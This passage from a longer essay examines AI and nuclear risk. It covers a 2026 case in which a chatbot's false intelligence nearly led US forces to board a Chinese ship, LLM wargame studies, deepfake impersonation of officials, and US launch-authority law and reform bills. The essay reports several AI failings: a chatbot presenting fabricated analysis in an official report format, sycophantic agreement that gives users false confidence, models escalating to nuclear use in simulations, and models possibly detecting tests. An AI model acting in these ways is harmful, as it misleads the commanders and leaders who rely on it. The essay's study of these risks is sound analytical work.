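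Later accounts disagree about who caught the error. CNN's report, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), credits "officials" who examined the analyst's report. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst, probably misreading that passage, since the analyst had used the chatbot and already knew AI was involved. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific. CNN asked that command for comment, but the excerpt doesn't name it as the analyst's employer.

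The evidence for the various details is uneven:

| Detail | Basis in CNN's article |
|---|---|
| US forces planned to intercept the ship | Four unnamed people |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two and one other person |
| The intelligence was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One person |
| How close the boarding was | "Just before" the operation, with no figure in hours or minutes |
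| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |

According to Ornedo's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026), it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A defence official neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling Ornedo that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had not immediately responded.

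This was a conventional operation involving two nuclear powers, and none of these accounts mentions a nuclear alert. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the episode could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, the boarding would have had to turn violent, China retaliate, and the fighting escalate until one side used nuclear weapons. Both governments would have had chances to stop before that point. The claim that the episode almost started a war is also one person's judgement, since Beijing might have responded to a boarding with a protest. But a chatbot's error apparently brought American forces within one order of boarding another nuclear power's ship, in a region where they were already at war.

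### What the chatbot added to an old kind of mistake

The United States made a similar mistake about a Chinese ship in 1993, long before chatbots. That summer, American officials accused the container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship, which spent weeks at sea while the two governments argued. Saudi inspectors with American advisers then searched its containers at the port of Dammam and found none of the chemicals. The US government refused to apologise, saying it had acted on credible intelligence.

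In 1993 the two governments had weeks to argue over the claim, and they settled it by opening the containers. In 2026, commanders acted on a flawed analysis that one analyst had produced with a chatbot. Schuler notes that its familiar report format apparently made it look like conventional intelligence. American analysts are supposed to describe how reliable their sources are and to separate evidence from assumption. Readers therefore take the standard format as a sign that somebody has done this work, but an LLM can write in that format even when nobody has.

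Biddle stresses that the error happened under direct human supervision. The analyst chose the question, received the answer and passed it on. People also prevented the boarding, by going back to the original intelligence instead of relying on the chatbot's account of it. They had time to do this because a ship moves slowly. In Blair's timetable, a president deciding whether to launch before warheads land would have about seven minutes, too little time for anyone to check the intelligence behind a briefing.

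Research on ordinary users suggests why the analyst may have missed the error. Defense One (2026) describes work at Wharton, an American business school, in which people using LLMs spent less and less time checking the results and sometimes relied on an answer they knew was wrong. It also describes a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with its users gave them false confidence.

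These findings seem to conflict with the West Point experiment, where cadets often rejected good advice from an AI, but the tasks were different. The cadets could see the aircraft for themselves and had answered before the advice arrived. Someone who asks a chatbot what a set of documents means may have no answer of their own to compare with its reply. No study has yet tested which pattern holds for intelligence analysts under pressure.

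The Pentagon is spreading these tools quickly. About 1.5 million of its workers were using its AI service, GenAI.mil, by June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). In September, the service had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If one in 10,000 of those users passed on a serious false claim that week, there would be 200 such claims. Most would concern nothing dangerous, and colleagues would catch many of the others, but it could be dangerous if commanders acted on even one. There is no public evidence that the analyst in the ship case used GenAI.mil.

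Different parts of the military use different tools and have no single standard for checking their output, according to CNN's sources. The same sources said comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Nobody has published details of those earlier cases, so it is impossible to say how often the checks work.

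Uncaught errors can also multiply. Intelligence officers have long worried about circular reporting, in which several reports seem to confirm each other but all come from one source. If the false report about the ship had stayed in a classified database and a second analyst had asked a chatbot whether China was arming Iran, the chatbot could have found that report and presented it as evidence. A commander would then see two reports that agreed because of the same mistake. Two sensors that share software lose their independence in the same way, but the problem is harder to notice in written reports because nobody tracks where each sentence came from.

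A partial remedy is to label every AI-written claim, link it to the original document, and have a second analyst read that document before forces act. This would probably have exposed the cargo error earlier. But the second reading uses up some of the time that AI was meant to save, and commanders are most likely to skip it when they are in a hurry.

### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence was already using a computer to estimate the danger of nuclear attack. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, ordered officers abroad in 1981 to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

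The fullest American account of the KGB's computer model is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence work for the White House. The study remained secret until 2015. According to the board, the KGB gave the model about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. The model used them to score Soviet power relative to American power, which the KGB set at 100. Soviet specialists thought their country was safe from surprise attack if it scored at least 60, and preferably 70. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

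The score looked precise, but it was meaningful as a warning only if the United States would attack once it was strong enough, and the computer could not test that assumption. By the mid-1980s the Soviet economy was falling behind, so a model built on that assumption would have indicated a growing danger of attack even if nobody in Washington was considering one.

The reports from abroad had a similar flaw. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later said that Moscow wanted its officers to watch for signs such as lights on late at the Ministry of Defence and a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid. He said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then read their reports as confirmation of a planned attack.

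In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters rehearsed the procedure for releasing nuclear weapons. It used new message formats and simulated a move through every stage of alert. KGB headquarters wrongly told its stations that American bases had gone on alert, and Soviet commanders raised the readiness of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, learned of unusual Soviet activity but advised against raising the American alert level.

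Historians still argue about how dangerous this was. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 judged that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. Six years later, the advisory board disagreed and wrote that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles uses archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue that its intelligence services recognised Able Archer as an exercise, having watched similar ones every autumn.

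Miles has the better evidence on what Soviet leaders believed, because no document has emerged showing that they expected an attack that week. The aircraft on higher readiness are still a reason for concern. A military can take precautions against an attack it thinks unlikely, and if Perroots had responded with precautions of his own, each side would have had a real reason to worry. No public evidence shows that the RYAN computer caused the readiness measures. RYAN is better evidence of how a government can build a fear into its own analysis than of a machine bringing the world close to war.

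An LLM can repeat RYAN's central mistake if the user's question reflects a fear of attack, even though it has no fixed list of 40,000 weighted items. If an analyst asks what evidence there is that an enemy is preparing to attack, a chatbot that tends to agree with its user will list some. The analyst could partly guard against this by also asking, in a separate conversation, for the best evidence that the enemy is doing nothing unusual.

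### How language models behave in simulated crises

Most experiments on AI advice in a crisis build on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. They had LLMs play the leaders of eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five LLMs tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

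Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, tested newer LLMs in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each LLM assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention publicly and chose an action privately, so it could bluff. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

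In 95% of Payne's games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No LLM ever made a concession or surrendered, although the ladder offered eight such options. The most any did was reduce the violence. Opponents responded to nuclear threats by escalating more often than by giving way. Such threats also have a poor record in real disputes.

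GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end and won none of them, but when Payne set a deadline, it escalated late and won 75% of games. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem a cautious adviser, which matters because a nuclear decision is likely to have a deadline.

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, published in August 2026, uses multiple-choice questions instead of games. It tested eight LLMs on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers, or about 315 per LLM per scenario. Between 8% and 23% of the answers to questions about escalation were to threaten or use nuclear weapons. When researchers gave an LLM the same prompt five times, all five answers matched for only 43% of prompts.

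These tendencies are fairly easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter reran the wargame by Rivera and colleagues with two simple changes that need no technical skill, and escalation fell substantially. They conclude that calls to keep LLMs out of national security work are premature. Their result weakens any claim that LLMs are aggressive by nature. But if a small change in the instructions can reduce escalation, another can presumably increase it, and a hurried officer may not know which kind of change they have made.

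### From games to advice for a real leader

LLMs used nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, but this does not show how often they would recommend nuclear use to a president in a crisis. The LLMs were players trying to win, while an adviser answers a person's questions and can be overruled. The games also began with a confrontation between nuclear powers and had no real casualties. Novels, strategy books and accounts of earlier wargames contain a lot of nuclear escalation, and an LLM that recognises a game may be continuing the same kind of story.

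Payne's games had no human players, but other wargames offer a useful comparison. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined declassified American wargames from the Cold War and found that the officials and officers who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the designers wanted to explore nuclear use. But by the historian Paul Bracken's account, a 1983 Pentagon game called Proud Prophet, with senior officials taking part, ended in a catastrophic nuclear exchange.

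*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared humans and LLMs more directly. More than 100 national security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and LLMs simulated teams of players in the same crisis. The humans and the LLMs broadly agreed, but differed significantly on particular actions. An LLM could therefore seem sensible in most tests but still give unusual advice about the most important action.

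The multiple-choice format also has problems. The benchmark's range of 8% to 23% combines nuclear threats with nuclear use, though deterrence consists largely of threats and a threat may sometimes be the less dangerous choice. It is hard to judge whether 8% is too high without knowing how often experienced officials would choose the same answers. Including a nuclear option in the list also suggests nuclear use, which an adviser writing freely might never mention.

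AI companies have released stronger LLMs since Payne ran his games. The newer ones may be less likely to escalate, or just better at detecting that they are in a test, so the results for GPT-5.2 are weak evidence of how the LLMs a government would use in 2027 would behave. But militaries can keep using older software for many years, so a headquarters may still be using a model with a weakness that the company has fixed in its latest product.

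### Why inconsistent advice may matter more than aggressive advice

Officers could learn to allow for an LLM that always leaned towards escalation to the same degree, as they do with a hawkish colleague. They would find it much harder to allow for one that recommended waiting in one run and a strike in the next.

If an LLM gave its most common answer with the same probability p on every prompt, the chance that all five runs would give that answer would be p⁵. Setting p⁵ equal to the benchmark's 43% gives p ≈ 0.84, so about one answer in six would differ from the usual one. Two headquarters that asked the same LLM the same question would get different answers more than a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough because p varies between prompts. An LLM may answer easy questions the same way every time but give its usual answer to hard ones only about half the time, and a leader is more likely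 to want help with the hard ones.

LLMs can answer crisis questions inconsistently even when they aren't limited to multiple choice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues let five LLMs answer in their own words and compared the meaning of the answers instead of the wording. They found considerable inconsistency in all five.

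An LLM's inconsistency matters most when the people relying on it can't see it. An officer who asks once gets one confident paragraph, with no sign that a second attempt would have produced the opposite advice. If the officer instead asks 20 times and gets 12 answers for waiting and 8 for a strike, it becomes clear that the LLM gives little reason to prefer either. Software could repeat the question and count the answers in seconds. An officer might still be tempted to keep asking until the preferred answer appeared, and then show the president only that one.

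An LLM's advice can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. If every headquarters used one LLM that always gave the same wrong answer, a president consulting several commanders might hear the same mistake from all of them and take it for agreement. Human advisers disagree partly because they know different things and have made different mistakes, so a president can learn from their disagreement. Random variation between runs of one LLM is much less informative, because every run shares the same training.

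### Fake calls and fabricated videos

Leaders are vulnerable to deliberate deception as well as to a chatbot's accidental errors. In November 2008, while gunmen from Pakistan were attacking Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert, according to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, reached the real Mukherjee, who denied making any threat. Pakistani officials insisted for some time that the call was genuine.

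The impostor did not need AI because a convincing manner was enough at a time when the threat was believable. In 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, reacted to an even cruder fake, a made-up news story in which an Israeli politician threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. He reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too.

AI makes such impersonation easier and more convincing. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious when the caller pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, and ended the call. In 2025 an impostor posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers and others, and left messages using an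 AI imitation of Rubio's voice. Most known attempts have failed, but that may only be because successful ones stay secret.

A fabricated video of a missile launch would probably not fool a government with its own satellites for long. Fakes are more dangerous when sensors cannot check them, such as a recording that seems to show a rival leader ordering an attack or a general announcing a coup. Even a fake that officials reject can push them towards action if the public believes it. In March 2022 a fake video seemed to show Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, telling his soldiers to surrender. It did little damage because the quality was poor, the government had warned people to expect such a fake, and Zelensky quickly answered with a real video. A leader in a bunker or out of contact could not have replied so easily.

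Knowing that fakes exist can also lead people to reject something real. At the end of 2018, President Ali Bongo of Gabon appeared in a video after months of illness, and opponents suggested it was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later. No one has shown that the video was fake. In a nuclear crisis, a leader might truthfully say in a recording that an explosion was an accident, and the other side might dismiss it as fake.

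Governments can reduce this danger by setting up secure links before a crisis and agreeing to treat threats or reassurances as official only if they arrive over those links. The hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 carried written messages, partly because its designers thought people might misunderstand speech. An impostor would find such a link much harder to imitate than a phone call. But like a president's code, it can confirm only who sent a message, and the message may still be false.

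## One leader's decision and proposals to check it

A president's launch order can be genuine and still be a terrible decision. The code on the card will match even if the president is misinformed, ill, drunk, frightened or reckless. No step in the American procedure requires anyone to confirm that the president is thinking clearly, so any protection against a bad order has to come from the law, advisers, or officers who hesitate.

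### Where sole authority comes from

Only the president may order a nuclear strike, though no statute establishes this rule. It began as President Truman's way of limiting what his generals could do, as Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. In July 1945 the War Department ordered the air force in the Pacific to drop further atomic bombs on Japan as soon as they were ready. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall told the head of the bomb project that using another would require Truman's express authority. A 1948 National Security Council paper, NSC-30, extended this requirement to any future war.

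The president's legal authority to order a nuclear launch comes from the constitutional role of commander in chief. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, fund the armed forces and make rules for them. Most legal experts conclude that Congress decides how the military is structured and equipped while the president makes tactical decisions, according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), which adds that the line between the two is not always clear.

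Almost everyone accepts that a president may answer a nuclear attack without asking Congress. First use, meaning a nuclear strike on an enemy that has not used nuclear weapons, is harder to justify. Executive branch lawyers say a president may use force without Congress if it serves important national interests and the expected fighting falls short of "war" in the constitutional sense. A nuclear attack seems hard to fit within that limit. But the limit has little practical effect, because courts have usually refused to rule on such disputes and could not rule in time anyway. The Congressional Research Service finds no legal barrier to first use apart from the law of armed conflict.

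### What an officer may refuse

The president's senior advisers cannot veto a nuclear order. In a September 2021 memo to Congress, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described himself as part of the "chain of communication" for such an order but not of the "chain of command". The Congressional Research Service summarises his job as joining the conference that authenticates the order and making sure the president understands the implications.

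Officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. A nuclear strike is lawful only if it serves a real military need, is aimed at military targets, and does not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. General Robert Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, has written that doubts about this would more likely lead officers to consult the president and change the order than to refuse it. General John Hyten, who held the same post, said in November 2017 that if an order were illegal, he would tell the president so, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options. A legal objection might change the target or the size of the strike, but the president could still use a nuclear weapon.

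At a Senate hearing that month, Kehler said that if he had doubts he would tell the president he was not ready to proceed. A senator asked what would happen next, and Kehler said he didn't know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told the same hearing that the president could have the defence secretary order the commander to comply, and could replace either of them. A refusal by either would therefore gain time and force the president to involve more people. That would help if the president was in a temporary rage, but less if the president was determined.

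Officers further down the chain of command have less reason to refuse. Military law requires them to presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal. Lawyers have already approved the ready-made plans in the Black Book, so an order to carry one out looks legal. The circumstances could still make it illegal, for example if no threat justified it, but a crew in an underground control centre can't see those circumstances.

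### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to be a Minuteman launch officer in California. He asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Richard Nixon was then in office and deep in the Watergate scandal.

The Air Force took Hering off the course. Its answers did not satisfy him, and he asked for a different job, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". He appealed, and the Air Force argued to the board hearing his case that a launch officer does not need to know whether an order is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. The board recommended his discharge in January 1975, the *New York Times* reported. He later worked as a lorry driver and a counsellor.

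Hering's discharge and its official grounds are well documented, but accounts of how he would have responded to a real launch order rest on conflicting recollections. General Russell Dougherty, who led Strategic Air Command from 1974, later said that Hering had always attached his own conditions to turning the key. Hering insisted that he had always promised to obey and had only wanted to learn what checks existed above him.

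If Dougherty was right, the Air Force had a serious reason to remove Hering. An enemy might doubt American retaliation if every crew first had to judge the president's mental health. But removing Hering did not answer his question. Nobody closer to the president was responsible for this check, although Hering had assumed somebody was.

### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

On two occasions, senior officials who were worried about a president reportedly tried to add a check of their own.

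In the last days before President Nixon resigned in August 1974, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check any nuclear launch order with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying it out. Newspapers reported within weeks that Schlesinger had been watching for irregular military orders from the White House. The claim about nuclear orders is based on what he recalled years later, as the journalist Garrett Graff recounted in 2017, and no written instruction has become public. Nixon never ordered a launch, so nobody knows whether commanders would have obeyed him or Schlesinger.

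The Milley case is better documented. On 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol, the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, phoned Milley. She announced the same day that she had asked him how to stop an "unstable president" from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley confirmed the call in Senate testimony that September. He said he had told her that the president alone could order a launch but could not carry one out alone, and that he himself was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. After the call, he met his staff to go over the launch procedure. He also spoke to his Chinese counterpart on 8 January to assure him that the United States was stable.

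Bob Woodward and Robert Costa describe the staff meeting more dramatically in *Peril* (2021). In their account, which relies on unnamed sources, Milley told the duty officers to make sure he was involved in any launch order, whatever anyone else told them, and had each of them confirm this aloud. In both versions, he held the meeting and reviewed existing rules. Neither shows whether the officers would have carried out a launch order without him. Under normal procedure, the chairman joins the conference if the command centre can reach him, but the order is valid without him. If the officers believed they had to wait for Milley, he in effect had a veto, although no law gave him one.

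Schlesinger and Milley may both have made a reckless launch less likely. But an official who can informally delay a reckless order can also delay a justified one, and the public has no say in who intervenes or when. Such a check also depends on who holds the office, since another defence secretary might have shared the president's intentions.

### Why removing the president takes too long

The Constitution offers two ways to remove an unfit president. Under the 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the 15 department heads can declare in writing that the president is unable to do the job. The vice president takes over as soon as congressional leaders receive the declaration. If the president contests it, two-thirds of both houses must agree within about three weeks to keep the president out of power.

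The handover is quick once the vice president and at least eight cabinet members have signed, but persuading them to sign is slow. Vice President Mike Pence refused on 12 January 2021, six days after the attack on the Capitol. Impeachment, the other route, is slower still. The House impeached Trump on 13 January, and he had left office by the time the Senate acquitted him a month later.

In Bruce Blair's timetable, American missiles leave their silos about five minutes after the president's decision. Removing a president from office could protect against one who had been visibly ill or erratic for days, but it could not happen in time to stop an order that nobody expected.

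### The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 7 April President Trump wrote that a "whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran made a deal and opened the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The same day, Vice President JD Vance said that the United States had tools it had not yet decided to use. Middle East Eye's *White House denies it is considering using nuclear weapons in Iran* (2026) reports that many people took this to mean nuclear weapons, and that a White House account on X called them "absolute buffoons".

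Joaquin Castro, a Democratic congressman, called on Trump to say immediately that he was not considering using nuclear weapons, according to The Peninsula's *US denies nuclear plan as deadline on threat to Iran 'civilisation' looms* (2026). Officials said Trump's threat referred to Iran's energy infrastructure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rules out using nuclear weapons to end Iran war*. Trump announced a two-week ceasefire within hours of the threat.

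He has ruled out nuclear use at least three times since. On 23 April, he said a nuclear weapon "should never be allowed to be used by anybody", according to Davenport (2026) in *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*. At the end of August, he called the question stupid, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*. In October, he said, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to", according to Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026), which cites a CNBC report.

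These denials have not satisfied his critics. Slovic and McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (May 2026) that Trump shows many of the psychological traits that could lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. Two weeks after the October statement, more than 200 groups asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026).

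There is no public evidence that Trump ordered or prepared a nuclear strike. The record consists of one extreme threat, one ambiguous remark and a series of denials. The October denial included a statement that nuclear weapons were unnecessary, which could change if the war went badly. The episode matters for judging the system because a worried congressman could only ask the president what he intended. If Trump had intended a strike, no law would have required him to consult the congressman or anyone else.

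### More options for the president

In September 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a closed Senate hearing that the department was giving the president more nuclear options to deter or respond to "a nuclear contingency". Klippenstein (2026) published the testimony in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* and appears to be the only journalist to have covered it. He expects the new options to include low-yield weapons and limited strikes.

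Colby has long argued that if a president can choose only between doing nothing and a devastating attack, adversaries may not believe a threat to attack. A smaller option makes the threat more credible and might kill far fewer people if deterrence fails. Critics worry that a strike that looks limited will be easier to order, and that the enemy may not limit its response.

Colby was describing responses to a nuclear danger, and in the quoted sentence he does not change who decides or announce a plan for first use. But planning affects how fast a president can act. If the strike a president wants is not in the Black Book, STRATCOM has to write a plan, and commanders can use that time to ask questions. Preparing more small strikes in advance would remove some of that delay when no attack is under way.

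### What the bills would do

Members of Congress have proposed limits on first use for years. The main current proposals are two matching bills, H.R. 669 in the House and S. 192 in the Senate. The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) would ban spending on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The requirement for express authorisation matters in a conflict like the one with Iran, where a president could otherwise argue that a nuclear weapon was just another weapon in a war already under way.

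The 2017 definition of first use, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, covered any nuclear strike unless the president determined that the enemy had "first launched a nuclear strike". A president who was deluded or lying could have met that test alone. Under the 2025 definition, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must first confirm to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies.

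The new wording does not make clear whether missiles in flight count as a strike or whether a warhead must explode first. If a warhead must explode first, the president would need Congress's approval to launch on warning, while enemy missiles were still in the air. If missiles in flight count, the two officials could confirm an attack in good faith because of a false alarm. Congress would need to settle this, since an officer with a few minutes to act should not have to interpret the wording.

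Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman, has proposed a lighter check. *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would require the defence secretary to certify to congressional leaders that the decision was valid and legal, except in the case of launch on warning. Elissa Slotkin, then a congresswoman, proposed an even weaker check in 2022. Her amendment, published by the House Rules Committee, would have required officials to notify congressional leaders before carrying out a nuclear order, but only "to the extent practicable".

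None of these proposals has come close to passing. According to BillTrack50, S. 192 had only seven sponsors in March 2026 and no recorded action since it was referred to committee in January 2025. H.R. 669 was still in committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Public opinion is more favourable. Dumbacher cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority.

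She thought the bills were unlikely to advance under the politics of the time, which have since changed. Democrats are set to control both houses after the November 2026 elections, according to CBS News's *Democrats want to force Trump to end the Iran war*. They could reintroduce the bills, but would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto. They could try to get around a veto by attaching a limit to a law that the president needs. Three senators are trying this with the Iran war. *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding* (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2026) describes their amendment, offered while the Senate negotiates a government funding bill due by 11 December. Even so, Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, sees no straightforward way for the new majority to end the war.

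A president might also ignore such a law. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) argue in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* that Trump has already defied Congress over Iran. A president's lawyers could declare that the limit unconstitutionally interferes with the president's powers as commander in chief.

But the law would also matter to the officers who receive the order. Under S. 192 they could check whether Congress had authorised the strike, which is a factual question, whereas today they have to judge whether it is proportionate, which is a matter of opinion. They would also have a precedent in *Little v. Barreme* (1804), in which the Supreme Court held a navy captain personally liable for seizing a ship on the president's instructions because an act of Congress did not allow the seizure.

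### Comparing the checks

The proposals address two failures. A president could start a nuclear war when nobody has attacked, or could mistakenly believe that missiles are coming.

| Check | Would it stop a reckless first strike? | Would it stop a launch on a false alarm? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress must authorise first use | Yes, if officers follow the law | Only if the law treats launch on warning as first use | A vote warns the enemy, and allies may doubt American protection |
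| A second official must consent | Yes, if that person is willing to refuse | Perhaps, but both people see the same false data | One more person to reach, or for an enemy to kill |
| An official certifies that the order is valid and legal | Only if the strike is illegal as well as unwise | No, under Peters's bill | Time for a legal review |
| No-first-use policy | Not by itself, as it adds no step to the procedure | No, because the president believes the enemy fired first | Allies lose the threat of first use on their behalf |
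| End launch on warning | No | Yes | The United States may lose its silo missiles |

The value of requiring a second person's consent depends on how likely that person is to refuse a reckless order. An official who would go along with half of all reckless orders would only halve the danger. The president appoints the defence secretary and can dismiss one who seems likely to refuse. The vice president is a better choice because the president cannot dismiss the holder of that office. In 2018 Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter proposed requiring the agreement of the next two people in the line of succession, usually the vice president and the Speaker of the House. The government already tracks where these officials are in case one of them has to take over.

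Jeremy Stone, then head of the Federation of American Scientists, suggested in 1984 that first use should require approval from a committee of congressional leaders. The committee would decide faster and more discreetly than the whole Congress. But the Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier, in *INS v. Chadha*, that Congress generally has to act by passing laws, so a committee veto might not survive a legal challenge.

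Certifying a launch order is narrower than consenting to it, because the official doesn't have to judge whether the order is wise. Certifying that the order is valid only confirms that it came from the president, which the codes already do. Certifying that it is legal adds a further check, but a disastrous strike on a military target might still be judged legal. Either requirement would still bring a named civilian into the decision, and that official might resign instead of signing.

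A no-first-use policy would affect planning more than it would restrain a determined president. If the government means it, planners could drop first strikes from the Black Book, and commanders would have stronger grounds to question such an order. China and India have declared no-first-use policies. American allies without nuclear weapons object because they want the United States to be willing to use its own if an enemy does them extreme damage by non-nuclear means. Dumbacher notes that weakening this promise could undermine efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, presumably because some allies might build their own.

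To guard against false alarms, Dumbacher describes a compromise called "decide under attack". After a warning, the president chooses a response but orders the military to wait until a set hour to carry it out. If no warheads land, the president can cancel the order. The decision would also be on record if the attack was real and killed the president. But silo missiles might be destroyed during the wait, and she expects the military to resist the idea because of its effect on deterrence and on allies.

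Some governments already involve several people in the decision to launch, at least on paper. Committees decide in India and Pakistan, and the leaders of Israel and Russia may need other officials to take part. For American bombs carried by allied aircraft, NATO's published procedure requires approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States needed Britain's consent to use an atomic bomb, and it obtained that consent before bombing Hiroshima. A nuclear state can therefore require joint consent, though no war between nuclear powers has tested any of these arrangements.

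### The case for a single decision-maker

Defenders of sole authority argue that during a surprise attack, requiring a second person's consent would use up scarce minutes and give the enemy another person to kill to block retaliation. They also argue that an enemy who doubts that retaliation will come is more likely to attack, so a consent rule could make nuclear war more likely. These are strong arguments, and most reformers accept them for retaliation. The Congressional Research Service reports broad agreement that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to consult Congress.

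They apply much less to first use. Peter Feaver told the 2017 Senate hearing that it matters whether the military wakes the president or the president wakes the military. In the second case no warheads are on the way, so the United States could spend a few hours on consultation without losing its missiles or its leaders.

Civilian control is another argument for sole authority, and it was the first. Truman wanted an elected leader, not a general, to decide whether to use the bomb. But members of Congress and the vice president are elected civilians too, so requiring their agreement would not give power back to the generals. The present system, by contrast, leaves senior officers as the last people able to object.

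The objection that a check would weaken deterrence is harder to dismiss, because the United States also threatens to use nuclear weapons first to protect its allies from a large conventional, chemical or biological attack. If Congress had to declare war and authorise the strike, an enemy could expect a long debate and perhaps a refusal. The debate might also provoke an enemy to attack before it lost its own weapons. These are real drawbacks of S. 192, but they apply much less to a rule requiring the vice president's agreement, since two people can consult in secret within minutes.

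The hardest case for reformers is a first strike that cannot wait. Suppose intelligence indicates that North Korea is preparing to launch a nuclear missile within the hour, and that only a nuclear weapon can destroy it in its underground shelter. Congress could not meet in time, and a president who waited for the consent of an official who could not be reached might lose a city. Yet the decision would rest entirely on an estimate of what the enemy was about to do, because there would be no launch for sensors to confirm. An exception for such cases would allow a president to act on the kind of evidence that is most likely to be wrong, and a reckless president could claim that any first strike qualified.

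## Handing the launch decision to a machine

If a government fears that an attack could kill its leaders before they order a launch, it can make part of the decision in advance. It can tell officers when they may fire without a new order, or build a machine that sends the order once it detects certain conditions.

### Permission given to officers in advance

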